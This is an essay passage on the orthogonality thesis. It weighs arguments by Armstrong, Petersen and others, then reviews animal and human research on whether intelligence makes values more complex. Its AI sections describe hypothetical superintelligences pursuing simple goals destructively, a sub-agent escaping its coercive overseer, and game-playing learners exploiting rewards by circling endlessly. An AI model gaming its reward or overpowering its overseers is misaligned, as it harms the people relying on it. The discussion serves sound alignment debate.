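Evidence about actual machines belongs to this second question. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, presents its test results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It describes systems that approach general intelligence as naturally acquiring common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. That may be good news about the machines people are building, but even many examples of machines with common sense wouldn't show that a machine without it is impossible.

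The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) made the stronger claim, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that the thesis fails for real intelligence because no machine could compute a realistic utility function. He thought that chatbots absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would, in his view, run into the *frame problem*: any real situation has so many interacting variables and possible outcomes that no physical computer could evaluate them all.

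Heylighen is surely right that no mind can examine every outcome. But chess programs can't examine every continuation either, and they manage by using rough estimates of what matters. A paperclip maximiser would need a vast store of such estimates about metals, markets and human behaviour, but they would all be instrumental and add nothing to its final goal. To derive a minimum complexity of values from the frame problem, Heylighen would have to show that such estimates work only for a mind that wants many things for their own sake.

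### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that the thesis was false if taken literally, because a mind that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long. *General Purpose Intelligence* therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Even a superintelligence can handle only so much complexity, so Armstrong also left out goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

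Armstrong's first argument was about ideal agents such as AIXI, a theoretical agent described by computer scientists that learns to obtain as much as possible of whatever reward it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but its mathematics doesn't depend on what the reward is for. Armstrong imagined giving such an agent a goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who says that no intelligent machine could have this goal must also say that the designer would fail, even with unlimited intelligence and time, and that a human society would fail even with enormous resources and a million years to try.

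Armstrong then turned to machines that people might actually build. He argued that if we can build a human-level AI, we can probably build one with the goals of some human being, and human goals vary a great deal. He listed religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. Human *instrumental* goals vary even more, because a frightened person will do almost anything a gunman tells her to do. Armstrong therefore suggested building a machine with two parts, one acting as the victim and the other as the gunman. The first part is intelligent and wants to survive. The second checks for progress toward some goal and threatens to erase the first if there is none. The whole machine then works toward whatever the second part measures.

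This trick seems less convincing at higher levels of intelligence. The frightened part still has survival as its own final goal, and if it became much cleverer than the gunman, it would presumably find a way to take the gun.

His argument about oracles is better, and it comes closest to showing that a mind can become more intelligent without its values becoming more complex. He imagines a human-level machine with one simple goal, connected to an *oracle*, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Whenever the machine has to choose, it asks the oracle what would happen if it took each action, and picks the one that serves its goal best. If the oracle is replaced with a better one, the machine's plans improve, perhaps beyond anything a human could devise, but its goal stays the same.

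One might object that the result is a mediocre mind with a brilliant adviser, and that the adviser may have complex values of its own. Armstrong in effect answered that every superintelligence already contains such an adviser, because it has to predict the consequences of its possible actions before choosing among them. Anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why this ability would stop working if it served a different goal. Armstrong also quoted an online commentator who had asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

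Armstrong used similar reasoning against moral convergence, the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same goals. If they did, their designers would fail to give them any others, even if the designers knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong thought this very unlikely. He was more cautious about rejecting the weaker claim that there are some kinds of goals that no superintelligence built by people could have, and he acknowledged that his arguments did not prove the thesis for such machines.

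Machine learning provides some evidence here. Dung noted that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, programmers can choose more or less any reward, and the system can become very skilled at obtaining it. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles for ever, very competently, because this scored points. But science, business and politics require a much wider range of abilities than a video game, and Dung left open whether a machine could learn them all from an arbitrary reward. If it could do so only from rewards for many different things, the minimum complexity of values would rise with intelligence, and Forste's idea that the greatest minds must be value pluralists would be much more plausible.

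### Petersen's reply

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, attacked the thesis by arguing that wanting paperclips is not simple. Do staples count as paperclips? What about clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap at a touch, or clips in a computer simulation? If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, a machine that destroys all the paper and everybody who might use it is not making paperclips. Designers could answer some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more. Petersen concluded that the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

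This leads to a puzzle that Petersen called "Hume's dilemma". If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some deeper standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want from life. Petersen's solution was that they make their aims more specific by looking for *coherence*, the best overall fit among their beliefs and desires. Coherence guides them, but it is too formal to be a goal in its own right.

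From here he tried to reach ethics. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves.
2. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
3. If it aims its descendants at its own goals, it should recognise that its makers aimed it at theirs.
4. So it will look to its makers' goals to complete its own, and will see that they wanted *useful* paperclips.
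5. It will find no sharp line between its makers' goals and those of other people either.
6. Making all these goals cohere is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

For the first step, Petersen used the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who ignores future Tuesdays. In it, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Bostrom had said that such a person could be an excellent planner. Petersen replied that she spends her time fighting herself, and that by Bostrom's own standards an agent ought to protect its present goals against its future selves' changes of mind.

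Petersen is right about staples. Like "maximise happiness", "maximise paperclips" is much longer in a program than in English, so this standard example of a simple goal is some way above the minimum complexity. But he concluded too quickly that the goal is incomplete because the words are vague. A program that counts paperclips will return some number when it scans a box of staples. If its counting rule is crude, its goal is crude too, but the rule still settles whether staples count.

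The step from descendants to makers is the weakest. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to give its descendants the same goal, since they will then make more paperclips. It has no matching reason to adopt its makers' goals. People are in much the same position. A woman's great-grandparents may have hoped that the family would keep the farm and marry within the church. She can fully understand these hopes, recognize that she owes her great-grandparents her existence, and still move to the city.

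The argument works much better for a machine whose goal already refers to its makers. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The machine has to guess what those values are, and it would be careful with people in the meantime, since harming them probably goes against those values. Bostrom commented that learning changes the machine's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. The example is close to his 1998 proposal, with the envelope in place of the word "good".

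Such a machine could end up acting on values as complex as all of humanity's, and greater intelligence would help it find them. That gives the old extrapolation limited support. But the complexity would come from the people who filled the envelope, and the machine would act on those values only because its designers had made the envelope's contents its goal. A machine with a different goal could read the same pages and use them to predict its opponents.

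Petersen conceded that his argument would not apply to a machine with a truly simple goal. He suspected that no such goal could support real intelligence, but he wasn't sure. Somebody might be able to specify a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, within stated tolerances, and set a machine to make as many as possible. In that case, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, because his argument needs several claims to all be true. (If six independent claims each have an 82 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 30 percent.) Four years later, he called his argument the best comfort he could find in response to Bostrom, though "pretty cold" comfort.

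## What the difference between animals and humans shows

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so even if it is true, intelligence might still have given humans their complex values. The extrapolation from animals to Powers depends on whether it did. Sullivan thought it obvious that humans have a wider range of values than animals, but he didn't argue that intelligence was the cause. Few animal studies address that question directly, but some compare how well brain size and social life predict particular things that animals seem to want.

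### How to find out what an animal values

In a choice test, an experimenter offers an animal two things and records which one it takes. This shows which one the animal prefers, but not how strongly. To measure strength, the experimenter can make both things harder to reach. Suppose a hen has to push through a weighted door to reach either food or a patch of dust to bathe in, and the door gets heavier every day. If she gives up on the dust at one kilogram and on the food at three, she wants the food more, at least when she is hungry. Repeating the test after a meal would show whether hunger changes how hard she will push to reach the dust.

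Neither method easily separates final goals from instrumental ones. A dog that fetches slippers may want only the biscuit that follows. The experimenter can stop giving biscuits and see whether the dog keeps fetching, but the dog may continue for a while out of habit.

Both methods also cover only what humans think to offer. People can easily tell that a dog has no views on fair trials, but they have more trouble telling what the dog cares about in the smell of a lamppost, because it can smell differences that they can't. Any list of values drawn up by humans will therefore tend to make humans look complex. Sullivan was probably still right, since people make sacrifices for strangers who will be born in two hundred years, and nobody has found another animal that does. But nobody has used any of the three measures of complexity to find out how large the difference is.

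Researchers have instead looked for particular values. In experiments on helping, they test whether an animal has the additional goal of others being fed. In experiments on fairness, they look for an interaction between two features, what the animal gets and what its neighbour gets. An animal that minds unfair treatment will value its slice of cucumber less when its neighbour has a grape.

### Helping without being asked

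*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) provides the most useful comparison of intelligence with social life. The researchers gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. They put a sliding board outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a bowl of food more than two arms' lengths from the handle. An animal that pulled the handle and held it brought the food within reach of the others. It could never get the food itself, because the bowl was too far from the handle and the board slid away as soon as the animal let go.

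Each group had five test sessions of 70 such trials, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. An animal that pulled just as often for an empty bowl was presumably playing, so Burkart and colleagues didn't count its pulls. In the groups that kept providing food, they blocked the bowl with a fine grid so nobody could reach it. An animal that had been pulling to feed the others should gradually stop, and marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, passed this check. The human subjects were three groups of kindergarten children in Zürich, aged four to seven, whose teachers stayed out of the room.

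Burkart and colleagues then asked which traits of a species best predicted how often its members fed one another. They used brain size as a stand-in for intelligence because it correlates with nonhuman primates' performance on many cognitive tests. The other possible predictors included tolerance at feeding time, cooperative hunting, several kinds of social bond, and how much infant care comes from animals other than the mother.

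Infant care was the best explanation by a wide margin. The researchers compared the explanations using the Akaike information criterion, a score that combines a model's fit with a penalty for extra factors. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. Brain size scored 19.9 points worse than infant care among the 14 nonhuman species, and 29.3 points worse with the children included. When brain size was considered alone, nonhuman species with larger brains helped slightly less, contrary to the extrapolation. That effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for infant care. The children helped about as much as the pattern in other primates predicts for a species that shares its infant care as widely as ours does.

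Lion tamarins and marmosets both have small brains. In the last regular session with one group of lion tamarins, a member of the group provided the food in 98.6 percent of trials. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, a marmoset with food will sometimes hold it out, call the young and wait for them to come and take it.

This result calls for caution. The dataset *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, and raises the question of whether testing more groups would have changed the conclusion. One unusually generous or quarrelsome family could shift a whole species' score.

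The result also depends on what counts as helping. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward, and that they used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. Burkart and colleagues distinguish help that answers a sign of need, which great apes do give, from help nobody asked for. Bonobos seem to fit this distinction. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave thirteen bonobos two tasks, including the sliding board, in which they could provide food for others, and found no sign that they wanted to. But *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* describes a test in which orangutans, which live relatively solitary lives, handed tools to distressed partners,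 while bonobos did not.

Small changes to a task can affect the results as much as the species tested. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, describes a giving task given to capuchins, chimpanzees, children and adults. Five-year-olds didn't choose the generous option. Seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward themselves, and chimpanzees behaved much like them. The capuchins at first did no better than the five-year-olds, but they became generous when the experimenters briefly delayed the reward, which made it less distracting. Only human adults gave unconditionally. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a monkey doesn't care about others.

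It's also uncertain whether an animal that helps its neighbour eat does so for the neighbour's sake. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that in some species that share infant care, the group punishes members who don't help. The grid rules out play as a motive, but a tamarin may still pull the handle to avoid punishment.

Despite these doubts, the study is a problem for the view that intelligence produces values. Concern for others is one of the first things people mention when they say human values are richer than those of animals. Among primates, spontaneous concern for others seems to be linked to how a species raises its infants, and monkeys with small brains show it.

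### Unequal pay

A sense of fairness seems a better candidate for a value that requires intelligence, because an animal has to compare its own treatment with another's. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) traces the experiments on this to a 2003 study of capuchin monkeys. The experimenter gave a monkey a small stone, then gave it a piece of cucumber for handing the stone back. When two neighbouring monkeys both got cucumber, they almost always completed the exchange. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkey with the cucumber often kept the stone or refused the food, and sometimes threw either one out of the cage.

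The evidence for this apparent indignation was weak. Only five monkeys completed the study, all female, because the males had shown no such reaction in earlier trials. The five also refused more often in a control condition with no neighbour, where the grapes piled up in the empty compartment next door. Over a session, refusals fell in this condition and rose in the others. This suggests that a neighbour made some difference, but five animals were too few for any test of that trend to reach the usual standard of significance.

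A monkey might therefore refuse cucumber because it objects to its neighbour doing better, or because it can see a grape and is disappointed not to get it. To separate these explanations, Ritov and colleagues found 30 suitable publications and obtained the original data for 23, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. They then estimated how much each condition changed the odds that an animal would refuse.

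The odds of refusal rose by about 67 percent when a better reward was in plain view, whoever got it. An animal that normally refuses 10 offers in 100 would then refuse about 16. The odds rose by about 29 percent when a partner got a better deal, which could easily have been chance. The most informative comparison used only trials with a better reward in view. In those trials, the estimated additional effect of a partner receiving that reward was almost exactly zero.

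The paper's title claims a little more than these numbers support. The 95 percent interval for the last comparison runs from a drop of about a third in the odds of refusal to a rise of about 40 percent, so the analysis could have missed a modest dislike of unfairness. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out all the research on dogs, which often reports such a dislike, because those studies count how many times a dog obeys before it gives up. They acknowledge that averaging over many species could hide an effect in one of them.

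Newer work offers some evidence for that last possibility. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* states the opposite result in its title, and only five of the 302 animals in the meta-analysis were bonobos. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that results on unequal rewards in capuchins vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or housing. It also reports that capuchins reliably share more with partners who have shared with them. If so, how a capuchin treats a partner depends on what the partner did earlier, which is a kind of interaction, although the monkey may only be protecting its future food supply.

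*Inequity aversion in dogs* compares the animal experiments with the ultimatum game, the usual test for people, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A person who rejects a low offer makes the outcome more equal, but a monkey that throws away its cucumber while its neighbour eats a grape makes it less equal. So even a clear result in monkeys would show that they resent being worse off, not that they want equal shares.

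Researchers who used equivalent procedures with people did find that social comparison mattered in addition to disappointment. If other animals lack this reaction, Sullivan was right that human values are more complex, and fairness is a good example. It is less clear that intelligence explains the difference. Ritov and colleagues suggest that humans came to care about fairness because they depended so heavily on one another. They also consider whether other animals lack the memory and reasoning to keep track of who got what. They think that may be true of some species, but chimpanzees appear able to compare alternative possibilities, so they may lack the motivation instead.

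### Brains and self-control

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the largest comparison that favours brain size, in which MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species using two tasks. In one, the animal learned to find food in a particular place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube without bumping into the side. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and social group size was not a strong one.

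Tests of self-control measure how well an animal can hold back, not what it wants. But this ability could still affect how complex its values can be in practice. An animal that always grabs the nearest food can't act on a preference for a larger meal tomorrow, or for staying on good terms with a rival. By helping an animal hold back, intelligence lets it act on values it would otherwise have to neglect.

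Brain volume is a crude measure of that ability. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes on this kind of task despite much smaller brains. But in *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) notes that brain size predicts performance among birds too. Comparing brain sizes may therefore be informative within a group of related species but misleading between groups. This caution also applies to the study of helping, though that study compared only primates.

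Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the data of MacLean and colleagues together with several other data sets. Five tasks that researchers had all described as tests of inhibition fell into two groups, which suggests that the tasks measure at least two abilities. Dunbar and Shultz argue that the harder kind of self-control helps monkeys and apes keep their group together, because an animal that would rather go on eating has to stop when the others move off. A troop of baboons is more likely to split up if it is larger or walks farther each day.

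Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for similarities between related species, saying that earlier analyses had found that doing so made no difference. They also disagree with MacLean and colleagues about whether social life matters, although both teams used some of the same data. Such data can't show whether intelligence lets primates live in demanding groups or demanding groups favoured intelligence.

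### Octopuses and social insects

Intelligence and social life go together in most studied primates, so animals that have one without the other help separate their effects. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes, yet most species live largely alone. They hatch without a parent to raise them, and many die within a year or two. If intelligence alone produced a wide range of values, octopuses should have a wide range of values.

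Octopuses want more than food. Keepers report that captive octopuses investigate and sometimes play with objects they can't eat, so curiosity doesn't seem to require a social life. But there is little sign that octopuses have anything like loyalty or gratitude, and it is hard to see how they would have acquired either. This evidence supports the social explanation only for social values, because nobody has counted an octopus's final goals, and it may have elaborate preferences about dens or textures that no one has thought to test.

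Honeybees have the opposite combination. A worker has about a million neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain, but she feeds larvae that aren't her own and will sting an intruder even though doing so kills her. A human who did as much for others would seem to have admirable values. But a bee may be following fixed responses and want nothing. If so, elaborate cooperation is possible without values, much as the chess program shows that intricate plans are possible with only one value.

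Cooperation of this sort is common enough to study. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* reports that systems in which helpers care for other animals' young have evolved many times in social insects, and in 9 percent of about 10,000 species of birds and perhaps 3 percent of 4,500 species of mammals. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* lists cooperative behaviour in animals as distantly related as ants, cleaner fish, ravens, wolves and elephants. Biologists can therefore compare many cases to see what usually accompanies cooperation, but they can't do the same for human-level intelligence, which has evolved only once.

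### One lineage

In the human lineage, intelligence grew together with language, culture and dependence on other people. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, add large and helpless babies, long childhoods and early social development to this list, and argue that these traits and brain size must have reinforced one another. Mothers provide almost all the care for their young in other living apes, but in humans, people other than the mother provide about half of it after early infancy.

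A simple equation shows why this makes the cause so hard to identify. Suppose that the complexity of values rises with intelligence (I), language (L), culture (K) and social dependence (S), and that each contributes separately:

change in complexity = a × (change in I) + b × (change in L) + c × (change in K) + d × (change in S)

Suppose each of the four rose by one unit between our ape ancestors and us, and complexity rose by 12. Then we can learn only the sum of their effects from the human case, a + b + c + d = 12. Intelligence might account for all 12 units, or 3, or none, and a Power with one more unit of intelligence and no more of anything else would gain the same amount of complexity. Studying more people doesn't help to separate the four effects, because everyone alive inherits the same four increases.

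The equation also favors the extrapolation by assuming that each factor has an independent, linear effect. Intelligence might add to a creature's values only if the creature lives among others whose opinions matter to it. And comparing apes with humans gives only two points, which fit a curve that levels off as well as one that keeps rising.

Values might even have influenced intelligence. Burkart and her colleagues suggested in 2014 that shared infant care gave our ancestors a new motive to help, and that this motive, added to the intelligence apes already had, led to collaboration, teaching and language. On that account, a change in values came first and made people cleverer. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* argues in reply that shared care doesn't go with large brains among nonhuman primates, and that marmosets and tamarins have small brains for their size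 and many offspring. This is a fair objection to shared care as an explanation of human intelligence, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence explains the motive to help, since marmosets and tamarins have that motive despite their small brains.

History lets us partly separate the effects of culture from those of intelligence. If Sullivan was right that children born a few thousand years ago were no different from ours, then better brains had very little to do with anything people have since come to want for its own sake, such as the survival of a wild species they will never see.

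The obvious way to avoid these difficulties is to change intelligence and nothing else. Biologists in Sweden did something like this by breeding some lines of guppies for large brains and others for small ones. By the fifth generation, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, the two kinds differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defended their earlier finding that large-brained females learned better, which other biologists had disputed. van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator, behaviour that would be risky near a real one, but that males with large and small brains behaved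 alike.

These fish belong to the same species, have the same ancestry and live in the same tank, so the experiments avoid most of the ambiguity in the human case. But a female that keeps away from a predator may be better at judging danger without wanting to stay alive any more than before. None of the experiments tested whether the fish with larger brains wanted more things.

So the premise that humans have more complex values than animals *because* they are more intelligent is only partly true. Some human values surely need human intelligence. For example, keeping track of fairness among many people takes a good memory. But intelligence probably had to act on motives it didn't create, and in primates the best-supported source of at least one of those motives is the way they raise their young.

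## What highly intelligent people show

Sullivan had seen no evidence that geniuses have more complex values than other people. The comparison is useful because both groups have the same kind of brain and the same long childhood, and often the same language and schools. If geniuses did have more complex values, their intelligence would be a plausible cause. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on intelligence and values, but most of it concerns how people reason about their values or which ones they rank highest, and very little concerns how many they have.

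### The list on its own geniuses

In December 1998, members of the Extropians list disagreed about whether very intelligent people have higher highs and lower lows than others. Anders Sandberg thought the idea that they do smacked of the romantic notion of the tormented genius. He wrote that psychological studies, which he didn't name, seemed to suggest that gifted people are more sociable and have fewer psychological problems than others. Cynthia Allingham answered that someone capable of higher highs can enjoy simple things such as a sunset, while an average person needs something more drastic. She also thought that lower lows teach people what to avoid. Sandberg replied that most depressed people learn little from their awful experiences.

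Another member thought that geniuses were noticeably more stable than average, though he joked about the size of his database. Scott Badger, a psychologist, agreed and asked everyone to consider how well adjusted the list's own members were. A member named Randy replied that he was a "genius" because he had scored at or above the 98th percentile on certain tests, and he was sure that most other members had too. He didn't think he was happier or more stable than most people. Badger, judging only from the members' posts, thought they valued rationality and had a healthy tolerance for ambiguity, but he was less sure of their social skills.

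One person in fifty scores at or above the 98th percentile, an IQ of about 131, so Randy's standard was far below Isaac Newton's level. A larger problem is that nobody in this discussion measured values. A contented person can have few final goals or many. Allingham came closest, because someone who enjoys sunsets for their own sake has a final goal that other people may lack. But she gave no evidence that intelligent people enjoy sunsets more.

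### Conflicts between values

The tolerance for ambiguity that Badger noticed is related to *integrative complexity*, a trait that psychologists have measured in thousands of letters, speeches and interviews. It describes how people structure their thinking about an issue, whatever they conclude. UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* divides it into differentiation (seeing several dimensions of an issue) and integration (seeing connections among them). Trained coders score each passage from 1 to 7.

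In *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (1984), Philip Tetlock applied this scale to confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam had held with members of Parliament in 1967. Coders scored ten paragraphs from each of 89 members without knowing who had spoken. In one example of a score of 1, a politician said that Britain had been living beyond its means, that everyone must tighten their belts, and that the matter was as straightforward as that. In an example of a 7, another described a tension between paying for welfare and encouraging private business, and said that no simple rule could resolve it because a lot depended on the pound, the trade balance and unemployment.

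A high score therefore resembles a high count of interactions, the third measure of complexity. The second politician, for example, gives welfare a weight that changes with the state of the economy. The resemblance is imperfect because some of those conditions may affect only which policy works best, and so concern his means rather than his final goals.

Tetlock proposed that people think in complex ways when they hold two values of about equal strength and those values conflict. Someone who cares far more about freedom than equality can settle most arguments over taxes by dismissing equality. Someone who cares about both has to work out when each should give way. Tetlock called this the *value pluralism model*. He expected moderate socialists to score highest, since earlier research suggested that they prized freedom and equality about equally, and they did:

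| Group | Members | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme socialists | 12 | 2.17 |
| Moderate socialists | 41 | 3.07 |
| Moderate conservatives | 24 | 2.65 |
| Extreme conservatives | 12 | 1.97 |

Age and education did not explain these differences. Tetlock inferred how much each politician valued freedom and equality from their party and their views on state control of the economy, rather than measuring it directly. Later tests of the model have given mixed results. Tetlock suggested that causation might run both ways, because people who dislike ambiguity may be drawn to ideologies with one overriding value.

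If the model is right, a person's reasoning becomes complex because of the values she already has. A brilliant person who cares about one thing would have little reason to make elaborate trade-offs, while a person of average intelligence who cares equally about her job and her children has to make them every week.

Nine years later, in *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993) compared the integrative complexity of 131 business students with their scores on the business school admission test. The students wrote short stories about six pictures. One story, about an engineer torn between his family and a promotion, ended with him still worrying. It received a 3 for complexity because the writer recognised both goals but didn't say how to reconcile them. Complexity was almost unrelated to the test scores,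 with a correlation of 0.08 for the verbal part and 0.10 for the quantitative part, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

This looks like good support for Sullivan. Tetlock and colleagues noted that the result is typical of groups whose average intelligence is well above the general population's. They suggested that complex reasoning requires a certain amount of intelligence, but that intelligence alone does not make anyone reason that way. Earlier researchers had found low positive correlations in other samples.

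### Tests of moral reasoning

Researchers have found a clearer relation between intelligence and scores on tests of moral reasoning. Most of these tests derive from the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He thought that as people mature, they pass through stages, from reasoning about rewards and punishments to taking other people's perspectives and weighing competing principles. In 1984 he estimated that a person's level of moral reasoning correlates with intelligence at 0.30 to 0.50.

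The Defining Issues Test is based on Kohlberg's theory of moral development. It presents six dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. For each dilemma, the reader ranks the importance of twelve considerations, and the score depends on how often she gives priority to those from the highest stages. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (1995), Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow gave the test to two samples of adolescents from the top 0.5 percent in ability. Both samples scored higher than average adolescents their age and higher than college freshmen four to five years older.

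As their title suggests, Sanders and colleagues wanted to know whether the test measures anything besides verbal ability. The worry is reasonable, because a clever fourteen-year-old who doesn't care about social contracts may still recognise that a consideration about them is more sophisticated than one about getting caught, just as she would recognise the better of two essays.

Cohn and Westenberg, in *Intelligence and Maturity*, examined the same worry about a different test, the psychologist Jane Loevinger's measure of *ego development*. Its scale runs from impulsive rules, such as "I want this, so I should have it", to a mature respect for other people's ways of living. Cohn and Westenberg combined 52 correlations from 42 studies with 5,648 participants. The average correlation with intelligence was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on which ability the researchers had tested. Squaring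 these figures shows that the two measures share between 4 and 12 percent of their variation. More intelligent people thus tend to be somewhat more mature by this measure, but there are many exceptions.

Neither test measures how many final goals a person has, and someone with simple values could still score high on a moral reasoning test. A strict utilitarian who derives every answer from the principle of maximising happiness could presumably rank the sophisticated considerations first.

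### Which values intelligent people hold

Several studies have asked people about their values more directly. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 gifted people in five groups (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006). Some of them completed the Study of Values, a questionnaire that measures six kinds of values: theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious. In *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) gave it to 203 people from the top 1 percent at age 13 and again 20 years later, to see how stable their priorities were.

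In *Gifted kids turn 50*, Brasher (2019) reports that the test scores and values of nearly 700 gifted adolescents strongly predicted the fields in which they would be eminent by age 50. For example, Lubinski and Benbow list theoretical values, along with mathematical and spatial ability and an interest in investigation, among the traits of a promising future scientist. Gifted people evidently don't all want the same things, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether they vary more than other people do.

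The questionnaire is also useless for counting values because it forces people to choose among the six kinds. A higher score on one means a lower score on another, and everyone's scores add up to the same total, so gifted people cannot have higher totals than other people. Someone who cares passionately about all six would get the same flat profile as someone who barely cares about any of them.

*Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) used a much larger sample with a wider range of ability, 15,552 Australian adults who took intelligence tests and a values questionnaire as part of a job application. More intelligent applicants gave more weight to self-direction, benevolence (care for the people around them) and universalism (concern for everybody), and less to security, tradition and conformity. These differences are in how much weight people give the same values,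 not in how many values they hold. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, describes all these associations as weak. Job applicants also have an obvious reason to appear benevolent, and more intelligent applicants may be better at doing so.

Most of the relation between intelligence and values came from verbal ability, which depends heavily on what a person has learned. According to Hedrih, abstract reasoning was related only to security and tradition. If intelligence itself gave people new values, abstract reasoning should be related to values at least as clearly as verbal ability is. Education may explain part of the pattern. PsyPost (2026) described research on parents in which the link between intelligence and progressive attitudes was stronger among those with more years of schooling. Among parents who had been to college,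 higher intelligence strongly predicted rejection of traditional norms. This suggests that what intelligent people value depends partly on what others teach them.

Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates obtained a more surprising result in 2025. They used *moral foundations theory*, which traces moral judgements to six basic concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes their two studies in the United Kingdom. In the first, 802 people answered a questionnaire about the six concerns, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 new participants did both in one session, after the researchers had publicly registered their hypotheses.

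Zakharin and Bates compared four predictions: that intelligence would make no difference, that it would strengthen all six concerns, that it would strengthen care and equality but weaken the others, and that it would weaken all six. The last prediction held in both samples, with more intelligent people endorsing all six concerns less strongly. The pattern was the same for men and women. Dolan calls the associations modest.

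This finding need not contradict the view that values grow more complex with intelligence, because a person who cares less about six things still cares about six things. If we halve all the weights in the formula for an agent's values, the formula is just as long and the agent makes the same choices. Weaker moral concerns would matter mainly when they competed with something else the person wanted, such as money or comfort.

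The questionnaire may also miss the kind of complexity that matters most here. Suppose a woman thinks loyalty to her family is extremely important, except when a relative has hurt somebody, in which case it counts for nothing. Asked to rate the importance of loyalty from 1 to 5, she might choose 3. A man who thinks loyalty is always moderately important would also choose 3. Their answers are identical, although only her values require an interaction weight. If intelligent people attach more conditions to their values, they could easily appear to hold those values less strongly. Dolan's article offers another explanation, that analytic thinking weakens emotional reactions to right and wrong. We can't determine from such ratings which explanation is correct.

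The two recent studies also seem to disagree about whether intelligent people care more about others. The more intelligent of Anglim and Marty's applicants gave more weight to benevolence, while the more intelligent of Zakharin and Bates's participants gave less weight to care. The studies used different questionnaires, and only Anglim and Marty's participants were applying for a job. Neither study measured how many things people want for their own sake, so neither tests Forste's impression that the brightest people pursue many independent projects, or Sullivan's impression that their values are no more complex than anyone else's.

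### Good conduct

The business students give some evidence of how people with complex reasoning behave. In 1986 and 1987, trained observers spent weekends with 94 of them, watching them at meals, in interviews and in a game of charades. Students whose stories were more complex described themselves as open-minded and empathetic, but the observers more often described them as inconsiderate, undependable and inclined to exploit others. Of the 100 descriptions on one of the observers' lists, 18 were significantly related to complexity, compared with about five expected by chance.

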